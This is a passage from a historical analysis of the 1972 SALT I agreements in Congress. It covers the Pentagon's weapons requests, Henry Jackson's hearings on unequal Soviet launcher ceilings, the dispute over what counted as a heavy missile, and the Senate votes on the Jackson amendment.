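The appropriation that followed provided $74.4 billion in new money, plus authority to transfer another $1.3 billion. It funded both the B-1 and the accelerated Trident, but Congress cut heavily elsewhere, leaving the total about $6 billion below Nixon's January request. The Chiefs had made research one of their three assurances, and the administration wanted to spend $1.2 billion more on it than the previous year, but the House committee allowed an increase of only $326 million. Congress paid for the weapons Laird had named to reporters but gave much less support to the general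 commitment to modernize.

Some people in the Pentagon were unhappy too. Robert Seamans, the secretary of the Air Force, worried that the Navy's growing share would come out of the other services' budgets.

### Warheads for hardened targets

In August the Pentagon began leaking a decision to develop new multiple warheads that could destroy hardened targets, meaning Soviet missile silos, command centres and nuclear bomb stores built to withstand attack. A Pentagon spokesman explained the decision that Wednesday, according to a *Baltimore Sun* editorial that Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, had printed in the Congressional Record on 11 August. The spokesman said the SALT agreements ruled out American superiority in numbers of missiles, and therefore "we are recommending technological superiority." He denied that the United States wanted the ability to destroy the Soviet deterrent in a first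 strike.

The editorial writers found this hard to reconcile with events in the Senate, where the administration had just endorsed Jackson's goal of equal numbers in the next treaty. They suspected the confusion might be deliberate.

These warheads raised a different objection from Trident, whose critics mostly complained about cost and haste. Unlike a submarine that is hard to find, which protects its owner's ability to retaliate, a warhead that can destroy a silo threatens the other side's ability to do so. A government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early. The Interim Agreement made the problem somewhat worse because it froze construction of new silos, which limited the number of targets, but left each side free to add warheads.

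Peter Pry argues in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the U.S., 1970-80* (2010) that most members of Congress already judged nuclear weapons by whether they left both sides able to retaliate, and regarded anything that looked like a first-strike weapon as dangerous. In 1970 Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, wanted to freeze MIRV testing on these grounds.

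Nixon argued for more accurate forces so that a president would have some choice besides the mass killing of Soviet civilians. Van Cleave made the same point in 1972 when Jackson asked him whether it was enough to be able to strike Soviet cities from submarines after the United States had lost its land-based missiles. Van Cleave called that "an intolerable situation" and wanted the option of limited attacks on Soviet forces.

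The spokesman's denial was believable in one respect, because warheads aimed at silos could not have destroyed the Soviet submarines at sea. It was less reassuring about the land-based missiles, which made up most of the Soviet force. Both sides were describing the weapon's accuracy, which gives a president more options because it lets a warhead hit the forces that the other government relies on to retaliate.

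### Was the agreement feeding the arms race?

On the day of the treaty vote, Edmund Muskie said in the Congressional Record that it was "ironic and bitterly disappointing" to take up SALT straight after a procurement bill that kept the strategic build-up going. He argued that arms control agreements had too often sped up the arms race in areas they did not cover, and he wanted these agreements to bring taxpayers an immediate cut in defence spending. In January, William Proxmire of Wisconsin had joined him in attacking a defence budget that was rising while the Vietnam War wound down. Proxmire and Allen Ellender of Louisiana, both on the Appropriations Committee, saw no justification for the cost of accelerating Trident.

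The dates weaken the strongest version of Muskie's case. The faster Trident schedule, the B-1 and the MIRV programmes all came before the agreement, so it cannot have caused them. The agreement may still have helped them get through Congress. Nixon told Rogers in June that all the pressure in Congress was towards a smaller defence budget, and Bentsen lost by only eight votes while the Pentagon was describing Trident as necessary for safety under SALT. It is uncertain whether any senator voted on that basis. The hard-target warheads fit Muskie's argument much better, because the Pentagon itself justified them by citing the limits on numbers.

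The administration replied that new weapons would give Moscow a reason to keep negotiating. Officials and journalists used the term "bargaining chip" for a weapon that a government pays for partly to trade it away. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon's Arms Control Press Conference*, Nixon called the agreements only a beginning and said he hoped to start the next round in October.

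Laird considered Safeguard, the American ABM programme, the main source of leverage the United States had over the Soviet Union. *Special SALT BriefNotes* states that in its four-site form the programme tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. Moscow wanted a limit on missile defence and accepted the freeze on offensive launchers along with it. Hunt concludes that without a credible threat to build Safeguard, the United States might have had to accept a larger Soviet lead in launchers.

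It is harder to tell whether Trident was a bargaining chip. Several senators called it a ploy to get the Soviet Union to limit its submarines. Laird denied this and said the country needed Trident on its merits, partly as insurance in case Soviet forces learned to counter the older Polaris and Poseidon submarines. If he meant it, Trident was not a bargaining chip, because the Soviet Union could not have gotten the United States to give it up through negotiation.

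Trident could still have put pressure on Moscow to agree to limits before the new submarines arrived, and the Defense Department favoured it partly for that reason. In April 1972 Brezhnev did accept a ceiling on submarine missiles, though Kissinger had detected little Soviet interest in the idea the month before. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff history mentions satellite photographs from that spring showing that Soviet submarine production had slowed while the yards modified their boats. Trident may have helped, but Brezhnev was not giving up much, since the ceiling also left the Soviet fleet room to grow.

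Nixon did not think he had negotiated from strength. He told Rogers that on offensive weapons "we didn't have any cards to play with", because the United States was not going to build more launchers during the agreement. He thought this was a good reason to accept the deal.

Later Soviet missile tests do not support either side very well. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* record an official's review of these tests some months after the agreements. The Soviet Union had first tested one new intercontinental missile before the signing and two more after it. Nixon asked what the United States had tested since May. "Nothing," Moorer answered, apart from routine tests of existing missiles. The American programmes had not persuaded the Soviet Union to hold back, but they had not provoked these missiles either, which must have been in development for years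 before Laird went to Congress.

The Nixon administration kept making the bargaining-chip argument after the evidence no longer supported it. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* describes a later budget that again requested new weapons as bargaining chips, this time to get stalled talks moving. The request included $1.3 billion for Trident.

### What became of the weapons

Every attempt to slow the Trident program failed, but the first submarine entered service three years after the date used to justify the accelerated schedule. The Navy later named the fifth boat of the class after Senator Jackson.

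James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in 1973, continued work on hard-target weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense Historical Office lists better accuracy and more powerful warheads for Minuteman III among the main strategic programmes of his tenure. Some of those missiles received the new warheads at the end of the 1970s. The need to destroy hard targets also led to the larger MX missile, which became an issue in the SALT II debate.

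The B-1 bomber fared worst. In June 1975 the Senate voted 57 to 32 against deleting its funds, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 206*. Less than a year later, senators voted 44 to 37 to bar spending on the bomber until February 1977, when a new presidential term would have begun (Voteview, *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 796*). Carter had called the aircraft wasteful during his campaign, and on 30 June 1977 he canceled plans to produce it. Ronald Reagan revived it in 1981.

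Carter chose air-launched cruise missiles, which existing B-52s could carry, instead of the B-1. The submarine-launched cruise missile that the Joint Chiefs had asked for in June 1972 became the Tomahawk.

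## The hearings on unequal missile ceilings

Henry Jackson spent much of June and July 1972 asking why the United States would be safe with 648 fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union. He was a member of the Armed Services Committee, which took testimony from 6 June to 25 July. The printed record, U.S. Congress' *Military implications of the Treaty on the limitations of anti-ballistic missile systems* (1972), is 592 pages long. The committee could question witnesses but had no vote on the agreements. In a memo of 12 June, since released by the CIA, an official wrote that the administration had hoped to give the Armed Services Committees part of the jurisdiction but had found this impossible. Jurisdiction stayed with Fulbright's Foreign Relations Committee. The memo also included an instruction to officials to clear any testimony on verification with the Verification Panel.

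The two committees had different concerns. Fulbright wanted to know why an arms control agreement required new weapons, while Jackson asked what the United States had given up.

### Kissinger's case for accepting fewer launchers

On 26 May Haig cabled Moscow that the groups briefed on SALT were mostly supportive and that Jackson was the real problem. Jackson had said that the agreement froze the United States at a 4 to 1 disadvantage in missile payload and left the Soviet Union free to multiply its warheads. He had also said that it let the Soviet Union equal and then pass the American submarine fleet. Kissinger had an answer to Jackson before the hearings began.

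In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger called the payload complaint absurd. His reply covered seven subjects, and on nearly all of them he compared the agreement with having no agreement, whereas Jackson compared it with an equal one. Without an agreement, Kissinger argued, the Soviet Union would go on building while the United States had no new launchers ready to build before Trident. "Agreement stops nothing on our side that we had planned," he wrote. He also asked whether Jackson had supported a faster submarine programme, or had any programme of his own that Congress might have passed.

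He conceded that the United States had a problem with the number of warheads the Soviet Union might add, but wrote that only a ban on MIRVs could have solved it and that a ban was unobtainable.

As a member of the president's staff, Kissinger did not testify before committees, but both Senate committees printed his 15 June remarks at the White House in their hearings. He argued that the launcher count was only one part of the balance. He said the agreement left out the forward-based systems and American bombers, which were better and more numerous than the Soviet ones. The United States also had about twice as many warheads and would keep its lead for the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Because of geography, the Soviet Union needed three submarines to keep as many within range of their targets as the United States could with two.

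### The same two arsenals by five measures

| Measure, 1972 | United States | Soviet Union | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers allowed | 1,710 | 2,358 | Soviet Union |
| Warheads, as a ratio | 2 | 1 | United States |
| Heavy bombers | about 450 | about 190 | United States |
| Missile throw weight, as a ratio | 1 | 4 | Soviet Union |
| Submarines needed for equal numbers on station | 2 | 3 | United States |

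The bomber figures come from the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that Kissinger's office wrote for the summit. The throw-weight ratio comes from Jackson. Kissinger attacked the conclusion Jackson drew from it but did not dispute the figure, even in private.

Adding the bombers to the launchers gives 2,160 for the United States and 2,548 for the Soviet Union, which cuts the Soviet lead from 648 (38 percent) to 388 (18 percent). The true gap was probably a little smaller, because the Soviet bomber total may include tankers, which carry fuel instead of bombs. A US intelligence estimate for 1 October 1972, posted by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files, gives a single figure of 195 for Soviet "heavy bombers and tankers". The count also understates the bombers' firepower, since Kissinger's office expected about 280 of the B-52s to carry up to 20 short-range missiles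 each.

The United States came out ahead when warheads were counted instead of missiles. Converting part of the Minuteman force to the three-warhead Minuteman III would raise the force's total from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without adding a silo. A submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles carried 160 warheads but counted as 16 launchers. Van Cleave objected that an enemy might see the same submarine as "one aim point". He thought the prewar number of warheads was nearly irrelevant, because an American president would have only those that survived a Soviet attack.

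In 1972 the United States led in warheads and the Soviet Union led in throw weight, the payload its missiles could carry. The Soviet Union had not yet deployed MIRVs, but once it learned to build them, it could put many warheads on each of its large missiles.

Kissinger's case works out most neatly for submarines. If three Soviet boats were equivalent to two American ones, the 62 boats the agreement allowed the Soviet Union equalled about 41 American boats, which is how many the United States had. But the ratio depended on missile range, because Soviet boats had to cross an ocean while American boats used bases abroad that were closer to the Soviet Union. A longer-range missile would shorten the Soviet boats' trip, and Kissinger's office knew that the Soviet Union had nearly finished developing one.

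The table leaves out forward-based systems because the two governments never agreed on how to count them. They were the weakest item on Kissinger's list. At the talks, the United States had refused to treat these aircraft as strategic weapons, and his own office wrote in its notes that they "cannot be viewed the same as strategic systems". But before Congress, he counted them as partial compensation for the United States having fewer launchers. If the aircraft did compensate for that gap, the Soviet Union had a fair argument for putting them under the ceiling.

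### Why Jackson wanted equal numbers

Jackson knew about all these advantages and thought they were temporary. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, according to the editorial that Mansfield placed in the Congressional Record on 11 August. In a permanent treaty, he argued, technology "cannot substitute for numbers."

The agreement would fix the launcher ceilings for as long as it lasted, but the American lead in MIRVs and accuracy could disappear because Soviet engineers could learn to do the same things. The Soviet Union would then have both the technology and the higher ceiling, while the agreement would bar the United States from building enough launchers to match. In May, Kissinger's office had predicted this objection almost word for word, expecting critics to say that the Soviet Union could catch up on MIRVs while the United States could not catch up on missiles.

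The reply in the notes was that American programmes would mature just as the agreement ran out. Trident would be ready to replace older submarines or add to them, and a new bomber might be ready too. This argument is good for a five-year agreement but fails for a permanent one. To that extent Kissinger and Jackson were defending different things, and Jackson's rule applied only to the next treaty.

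Van Cleave and Kissinger disagreed mainly over whether the first agreement would shape the second. Van Cleave asked why the Soviet Union would use SALT II to give up its gains from SALT I, or make concessions it had already refused. He expected the United States to enter the next talks with less leverage because it had already limited the missile defences that Moscow most wanted to stop. Kissinger thought the prospect of Trident and the B-1 would make the Soviet Union more willing to bargain.

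Van Cleave also thought that the vote itself would do damage, because Congress would be formally approving a Soviet lead and making it "the law of the land" rather than just living with it. He was teaching in Europe that summer and reported that defence specialists there were worried about what this meant for the American promise to protect them. The argument is hard to test, since allies had other reasons to doubt the promise. Laird had made a similar claim in February, however, when he told Congress that a substantial Soviet lead in missile submarines could have a tremendous effect on American foreign policy, though three months later he was defending an agreement that permitted such a lead.

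Jackson assumed that launchers were the numbers to equalize, though he had complained just as strongly about payload. This left a gap in his argument, because two countries with the same number of silos could still have very different numbers of warheads. Hubert Humphrey, by contrast, cited testimony by Moorer on 3 August that the two arsenals would be virtually identical over the five years, along with press projections that put the United States ahead. He told the Senate that the country would have enough in either case (his speech is in the Congressional Record).

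Trading one kind of advantage for another also proved difficult to write into an agreement. In a 1974 briefing, the record of which is in the Ford Library, officials told reporters that they had tried to offset the Soviet lead in launchers with an American lead in MIRVed missiles, but had found it very hard to settle how many launchers were worth how many MIRVed missiles.

### Had the agreement stopped anything?

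The administration's best argument in the hearings was that it had halted a Soviet build-up. Laird told the Armed Services Committee that the agreements had "applied brakes to the momentum" of Soviet missile deployments. Officials forecast that without an agreement the Soviet Union would build 1,000 more ICBMs in five years and expand its fleet of modern Y-class missile submarines to more than 90.

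On 25 July, Jackson used Van Cleave's testimony to attack these forecasts. Van Cleave had worked for Laird's office from 1969 to 1971 and had advised the SALT delegation, so he knew the earlier estimates. A forecast of 1,000 more ICBMs meant 200 a year. The Soviet Union had built ICBMs at about that rate during the talks, when its total rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. But Van Cleave pointed out that the Pentagon's last two annual reports had described construction as coming to a stop, and that the latest had said the Soviet Union might already have finished building its SS-9, SS-11 and SS-13 silos. Jackson asked whether officials had distorted the estimates to defend the agreements. Van Cleave said he had no way of knowing.

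Kissinger's office had the same doubt. In its May notes, it conceded, "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers," but added that now they could not. So the forecast of 1,000 new ICBMs looks inflated, and at least some defenders of the agreement had reason to think so.

Van Cleave was less convincing on submarines. He started from the Pentagon's projection of 41 or 42 Y-class boats at the end of 1973, added eight a year, and got about 69 by mid-1977, not far above the 62 that the agreement allowed. Kissinger's office had written that the Soviet Union already had about as many boats as the United States, counting those still under construction. Adding eight or nine a year to 41 gives 81 to 86 after five years, close to the 80 to 85 in the office's notes but short of the figure of 90. Most of the difference between the two projections comes from whether the starting count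 covers only boats at sea or also those under construction. The agreement probably did hold the Soviet fleet below what the yards could have produced, though no one can say how many boats Moscow wanted.

John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, went further than Laird. He told the committee that the limit on numbers would probably "slow or interrupt" improvements in Soviet missiles as well, since the next advance would have to wait for better hardware. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), which collects such testimony as an argument against SALT II, replies that the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new ICBMs in 1974 and that three of them carried MIRVs. The paper is right that Foster was wrong, but it goes too far in concluding that SALT I did not slow the Soviet Union at all, because construction of new silos, which the agreement covered,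 did stop. Laird had said in February that he expected the important Soviet changes to be in quality and that these were his greatest concern. The agreement did little to prevent them.

### Minuteman and the 313 large silos

Jackson's most specific fear was that accurate Soviet warheads might one day destroy most of the Minuteman force, 1,000 American ICBMs in fixed silos, before the missiles could be launched. In October 1970 he had asked Smith what the United States could do if this happened. Smith replied that under the American proposal of the time, the country could strengthen the silos, build up to 250 large missiles, or move some of the force to sea.

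Jackson read that answer aloud in July 1972 and asked Van Cleave what remained of it. The 250 large missiles were gone. The United States could move only its 54 old Titan launchers to sea, and it had unilaterally promised not to deploy mobile ICBMs. The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors at one missile field, which Van Cleave considered strategically insignificant. "If these things are given away," he said, the country clearly could not defend the force. He feared this would leave the United States with launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles as soon as radars report an attack. Jackson called that one of the most destabilizing things imaginable, since a false alarm could start a war.

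The most likely threat was the next generation of heavy Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union had 313 large silos for the SS-9, and the Interim Agreement let it put a new missile in each of them. Jackson asked how refitting all 313 in five years would compare with what the Soviet Union could have done without an agreement. Van Cleave answered "virtually the same," because refitting about 63 a year would be slightly faster than the Soviet Union had ever deployed the SS-9. A programme of that size, plus replacements for the smaller SS-11, could occupy nearly all Soviet ICBM production, so a ban on new silos would constrain the Soviet Union very little if it planned to spend five years refitting its old ones.

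Kissinger replied in his message to Haig that the agreement had at least fixed the number of heavy missiles, which "could have run free indefinitely". Both men were right, and later Soviet deployments show how much each argument mattered. General Rowny recalled in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the SS-9's replacement, the SS-18, carried ten warheads. If all 313 silos had held a ten-warhead missile, the Soviet Union would have had 3,130 warheads on its heavy missiles alone, nearly three for every American ICBM. With no ceiling on silos, it could have had more.

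Officials had been more relaxed about the timing. Allison told Jackson he estimated, though he also called it speculation, that the Soviet Union would not put MIRVs on all its SS-9s and deploy new missiles as accurate as Jackson had in mind. Smith saw no possibility that within five years it would be able to destroy anything like 95 percent of American ICBMs. Paul Nitze, another negotiator, was more cautious when Jackson questioned him. He said the main task of the next talks would be a phased reduction in the throw weight of large land-based missiles. Foster also said the government could put off a solution for Minuteman but should not ignore the problem.

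Allison underestimated the Soviet Union. Smith's forecast is harder to fault because he limited it to five years and to a very high kill rate. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the Pentagon's history of Laird's three successors, describes the combination of throw weight, accuracy and MIRVs as "emerging as a real threat" to Minuteman. It estimates that a couple of hundred such missiles could have destroyed the most accurate American ones in a surprise attack. This serious problem came later than Jackson feared, and Nitze was the witness who described it best.

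The SS-18 justifies Jackson's questions better than it justifies his remedy. An equal ceiling of 1,618 ICBMs, for example, would have left all 313 Soviet heavy missiles in place and allowed the United States about 560 more silos, which it had no plans to build. Nitze's proposal to cut throw weight would have addressed the threat directly, but the United States had nothing comparable to offer in exchange.

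Van Cleave also described how a successful attack on Minuteman might unfold. The Soviet Union would use perhaps a quarter of its forces to destroy the land-based missiles and bombers, and keep the rest to threaten American cities. A president with only submarines left could then either do nothing or attack Soviet cities, knowing that American cities would be next. But a single surviving Poseidon submarine carried 160 warheads, and Soviet leaders would have to risk their country on the belief that no president would use them. Van Cleave answered that they did not need to attack, because he expected the mere possibility to make them more willing to take risks in a crisis.

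### What counted as a heavy missile

The ban on converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones depended on a definition of "heavy" that the two sides never agreed on. American negotiators had proposed a dividing line of 79 cubic metres. Smith told the Armed Services Committee that the Soviet side considered a number unnecessary, since both sides "knew what was meant" by heavy and light. The United States then declared on its own that it would treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the Soviet SS-11, the largest existing light missile.

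Kissinger did not present this as a problem on 15 June. He told members of Congress that the ban was secure because significantly enlarging the silos was also banned. He had written to Haig that the American declaration also put the Soviet Union "on notice", and that a much larger replacement for the SS-11 could endanger the agreement.

Limiting the size of a silo only loosely limits the size of the missile inside. The two governments had understood a significant enlargement to mean more than 10 to 15 percent. Making a silo 15 percent wider and deeper increases its volume by 52 percent, and engineers can also leave less empty space around the missile.

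In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing some SS-11s with the SS-19, which was more than 60 percent larger in volume, according to the Heritage Foundation. Rowny credited it with six warheads. It exceeded the American definition of a light missile, but that definition had never bound the Soviet Union, and the United States did not withdraw from the agreement. By 1979 the American arms control agency's glossary listed the SS-19 as the heaviest of the light missiles. Jackson's side was right about this in 1972, on evidence available at the time, because a government that refuses to put a number in an agreement may well want the freedom to exceed it.

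### Two Soviet totals that nobody had agreed

The figure of 1,618 Soviet ICBMs was only an American estimate, so critics could reasonably ask how the United States would prove that the Soviet Union had violated a ceiling it had never accepted in writing. The press could not settle on a total. The August editorial gave the Soviet Union 2,130 launchers of all kinds, while the administration's figures and the Protocol allowed it 2,358.

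The missing number was a drafting flaw that turned out not to matter much. At his press briefing on 15 June, Kissinger warned that if the Soviet Union challenged numbers about which the United States had left no doubt, it would endanger "the whole basis of this new relationship". His warning was never tested on this point. The intelligence estimate for October 1972 gives 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers in operation, which leaves room for about 90 still under construction. Some months later, according to the State Department's minutes, James Schlesinger, soon to be secretary of defense, told the National Security Council that the ceiling was 1,618, the number in operation or being built on 1 July. Rogers had used the same number for 26 May, so American intelligence had apparently not found the Soviet Union rushing to start new silos in the five weeks before the freeze.

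Jackson's charge about submarines was more serious, because it involved a number that the agreement did contain. Under the Protocol, the Soviet Union did not have to scrap anything until it passed 740 submarine launchers. Jackson said Moscow had overstated how many submarines it had. If so, it could build the missing ones without giving up any old missiles.

The figures that Kissinger's office used in May give the charge some support. The notes put the number of Soviet submarine missiles at about the same as the American number, or roughly 656, which is 84 short of 740. About 30 of the 740 were on old Hotel-class boats, which the notes may not have counted, and allowing for them reduces the gap to around 54. At 16 missiles a boat, the Soviet Union may have received credit for three to five submarines that American intelligence could not find.

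The October estimate does not settle the matter. It gives 516 Soviet submarine launchers in operation, so the other 224 would have to have been in the shipyards. That is plausible, since 224 launchers is 14 boats, or less than two years' production at eight or nine a year. A satellite can photograph a submarine at a pier much more easily than one inside a building hall, and the ceiling the United States had agreed to depended partly on submarines still in the halls. Even if Jackson was right, the excess explains at most 84 launchers of the Soviet Union's 648-launcher lead.

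### Van Cleave on how the United States had bargained

By the time Van Cleave appeared on 25 July, the Foreign Relations Committee had already approved both agreements. He said he could not recommend them but did not imagine that the Senate would reject an agreement the president had signed. He advised senators to vote "Yes, but", with the "but" consisting of new weapons and a strict time limit. Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, had taken a slightly milder position. Van Cleave's summary was that Teller was unhappy with the agreements but accepted them because there was little else to do.

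He testified for two hours, one public and one closed, and the administration's position received little attention. Stennis left to manage the procurement bill on the Senate floor, and Jackson spent the rest of the morning questioning a witness who agreed with him, often with leading questions.

The closed session took place before a subcommittee that Jackson chaired, and its transcript appears in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973). James Buckley, who would vote against the ABM Treaty nine days later, also attended. Van Cleave explained why he thought the terms had worsened over two and a half years. When the talks began, each side had about 1,040 ICBM launchers by his count. He said American officials then bargained mostly with one another. Each agency made concessions, and American negotiators presented the resulting compromise to the Soviets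 as a reasonable final position, with nothing in it to trade away. The Soviet negotiators could repeat their own demands and wait, and each delay weakened the American position because the Americans treated an agreement as urgent.

The Joint Chiefs' experience in 1970, when Nixon proposed a lower ceiling than they wanted, partly supports Van Cleave's account. But he was describing the official delegation, which did little of the important bargaining. Delay also hurt the United States because the Soviet Union was building missiles and the United States was not, and a tougher opening position would not have changed that.

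Near the end of the public hearing, Jackson asked whether the present agreements would be acceptable as permanent ones. "Definitely not," Van Cleave said. The administration also agreed with Jackson on this question, since Smith's statement of 9 May had treated five years without a fuller agreement as possible grounds for withdrawal. Nobody had yet put in writing the standard that a permanent agreement would have to meet.

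## The Jackson amendment, from first draft to law

Jackson wanted Congress to write into the law approving the Interim Agreement what a permanent treaty should contain. His first draft also included a threat to end the agreement if the Soviet build-up continued. The text that the White House accepted in early August left out that threat. In it, Congress stated a policy, made a request of the president and called for more weapons research.

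Hugh Scott, the Republican leader, sponsored the amendment with Jackson, and many senators called it the Jackson–Scott amendment. By 14 September, the day of the vote, Jackson counted 43 other senators as supporters, and Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire joined them that afternoon.

Some opponents still read the amendment as making the original threat. The Congressional Record for that day includes a speech by Harold Hughes of Iowa, probably written a month earlier, since he described the Senate's approval of money for Trident as only two weeks old. Hughes thought the United States would be treating improved Soviet weapons as grounds for abandoning both agreements while it paid for Trident, the B-1 and a cruise missile of its own, and that Moscow could apply the same test and withdraw first. This is a good objection to a text that makes Soviet deployments the trigger, but in the version the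 Senate voted on, the trigger was a failure to reach a fuller treaty.

### The three clauses

Jackson's text opened with a sentence about wanting a stable balance that kept the peace, then covered the survival of American forces, equal future limits, and research.

In the survivability clause, Congress supported the "stated policy" that American supreme interests could be in danger if the United States and the Soviet Union failed to conclude a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years and that failure threatened the survivability of American deterrent forces. A force is survivable if enough of it would remain after an enemy attack to strike back.

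The ABM Treaty used the term "supreme interests" for grounds for withdrawal, and Smith had already announced the policy to the Soviet delegation on 9 May. But Smith had set only one condition, five years without a fuller agreement. Jackson's text added a second, a threat to American forces, so Congress's test was slightly harder to meet than the one the president's own negotiator had set. William Spong, a Virginia Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, read the clause as a restatement of the existing right to withdraw, and Congress did not promise to use that right.

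Congress recognized the principle of equality in the ABM Treaty, which set the same limits for both countries. It then asked the president to seek a treaty whose ceilings on "intercontinental strategic forces" would be no lower for Americans than for the Soviet side.

Jackson's wording applied to the limits in a treaty, not to the forces each side actually had. Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat, explained that the United States would not need absolute numerical equality, only the right to equality if it wanted it. A treaty with a common ceiling of 2,400 would satisfy the clause even if the United States never built more than 2,000 missiles and bombers. Congress objected to a lower ceiling for the United States but not for the Soviet Union.

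The amendment did not specify what to count, and its supporters disagreed. Jackson told the Senate that he meant ICBMs, submarine missiles and long-range bombers, with each side free to choose its own mix, which amounts to equal combined totals. Ervin did not want the United States to be permanently inferior in any of the three. Clifford Hansen of Wyoming, one of the sponsors, thought the rule would apply to numbers of missiles or to throw weight, whichever a treaty limited. Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican, noticed that the sponsors were claiming more than they had written, and he could vote for the amendment because its wording was open to interpretation.

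Jackson hoped to reach equality by getting the Soviet Union to reduce its forces. He cited the precedent of the United States cutting its planned ABM sites from four to two. Edmund Muskie thought a demand for matching numbers would either wreck the talks or lead both sides to build up to parity in every kind of weapon. The clause allowed equality through either reductions or more building.

Robert Dole of Kansas defended the amendment by citing the London naval conference of 1930, where Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on ratios of warships. Japan demanded complete equality in 1935, did not get it, and walked out. Dole blamed the collapse on Britain and the United States because they had not resisted Japanese expansion in China. His example better supports a point he did not make, that a country held to a lower limit may stay in an agreement only while it feels weak.

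In the amendment's last clause, Congress declared that the success of the agreements, and the chance of better ones, depended on a vigorous programme of research, development and modernization. The Joint Chiefs had asked for the same things in two of their three assurances, but the clause did not include the third, on intelligence.

Senators who disliked the new weapons could have taken this language as an advance promise to pay for them. But Jackson had told them on 11 August that he did not intend it to affect any particular purchase, and that Congress should decide each one separately. That assurance mattered to Spong, who had opposed funding to speed up Trident but voted for the amendment.

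### What "urges and requests" bound

The joint resolution was law, but not all of it was binding. Its operative part authorized the president to approve the Interim Agreement, and Congress did not make that approval conditional on what he did in the next talks. Nixon could have proposed unequal limits the following month without breaking the law or losing the agreement.

Senators on both sides understood this. Fulbright said that the votes expressed the Senate's views and that the president would do as he pleased. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who thought the amendment too weak, wished it had "the full force and effect of law" but called it only advisory. Muskie argued that the amendment would close off options the negotiators might need if it was binding, and that otherwise it was meaningless and could only do mischief.

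Muskie's dilemma leaves out the Senate's power over the next agreement. Under the two-thirds rule, 34 senators can defeat a treaty when all 100 vote, and Jackson already had 45 names on his text, including his own. Spong described the clause as notice to the Soviet Union that an agreement without "a type of equality" would probably meet obstacles in the Senate.

Even so, the 45 names did not guarantee 45 votes against an unequal treaty. Spong himself expected senators to consider any circumstances in which equal numbers proved unnecessary. But Jackson had obtained a public statement that supporters of an unequal treaty would later have to explain away.

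Fulbright worried more about the Soviet leaders than about Nixon. He feared that they would see the vote as a switch from overall equality to superiority and decide that there was no point in negotiating. Alan Cranston of California, who had just returned from Moscow, agreed that talks would stall if American negotiators had to refuse to discuss whole classes of weapons. Cranston admitted that most of his information came from Americans in Moscow.

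### Why the White House endorsed the text but not Jackson's reading

On 9 August Nixon's press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, said that the amendment was consistent with American policy and that senators were free to interpret it for themselves. Jackson had said that the amendment kept nuclear forces in Europe out of any future calculation of equality, but Ziegler said, "The United States does not endorse that elaboration." He wanted to leave the matter to negotiations.

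The administration gave up little by endorsing the amendment. Its own proposal of August 1970 had set the same total for both sides, and that summer its witnesses had told senators that the administration would not accept the present limits permanently. Smith had already announced the policy on the five-year deadline, and the rest of the amendment was only a request.

The disavowal is harder to explain, because in practice the administration agreed with Jackson about the aircraft in Europe. When Spong asked about them at the hearings, Rogers answered that the United States had refused from the beginning to negotiate over forward-based systems and had told its allies so. The White House was therefore refusing to commit publicly, before the talks began, to a position it already held.

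The White House had good reason to keep its distance from the view that forward-based systems did not count. In June, Kissinger had answered critics of the Interim Agreement by arguing that bombers and forward-based systems made up for the American shortage of launchers. Without forward-based systems, he would lose part of that argument, and an agreement that the president had described on Soviet television as fair to both countries would look like an admission of inferiority. Several of Jackson's opponents quoted Kissinger to the Senate for this reason. Ziegler did not offer this explanation, but his statement left Kissinger's argument intact.

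The senators had less flattering explanations. Muskie thought Nixon had taken a hawkish line on weapons to sell the agreement to the right wing of his party. John Pastore, a Rhode Island Democrat who supported both the agreement and the amendment, thought officials wanted the amendment's substance because they knew they had "picked up the short end" in Moscow but would not admit it. Muskie's theory fits the 1971 tapes, on which Nixon and Kissinger discuss how to win over conservatives. Pastore was guessing about motives, though Nixon had privately told Rogers that he had nothing to bargain with on offensive weapons.

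The two-part position gave senators different impressions of the amendment, and the confusion helped it pass. Hansen told the Senate that the White House and the secretary of state supported the amendment. William Saxbe, an Ohio Republican who disliked it, said White House representatives had assured him that it would not materially affect future negotiations. Muskie thought the administration had blundered by endorsing the text before settling what "intercontinental strategic forces" meant.

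### The votes of 14 September

After arguing about Jackson's text for several weeks, the Senate voted to limit debate to a total of one hour per senator.

| Proposal | Moved by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Jackson's text with a call for "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency" | Fulbright | Rejected, 38–48 |
| Strike the word "intercontinental" | Symington | Rejected, 38–51 |
| Change "leading to" a prudent posture to "as required by" one | Javits, Mathias | Accepted, no roll call |
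| Replace the equality request with "overall equality" in nuclear strength | Muskie | Rejected, 35–55 |
| Add "under present world conditions" to the research clause | Cranston, Taft | Accepted, no roll call |
| The Jackson amendment | Jackson | Adopted, 56–35 |
| Ask the president to seek talks on arms reductions | Cranston, Taft | Accepted, no roll call |
| Oppose the development of a first-strike potential by either side | Brooke | Accepted, no roll call |
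| The whole resolution | | Passed, 88–2 |

Jackson won every roll call by at least ten votes. He accepted changes to his amendment only when they did not alter the equality clause.

### Fulbright's "overall equality"

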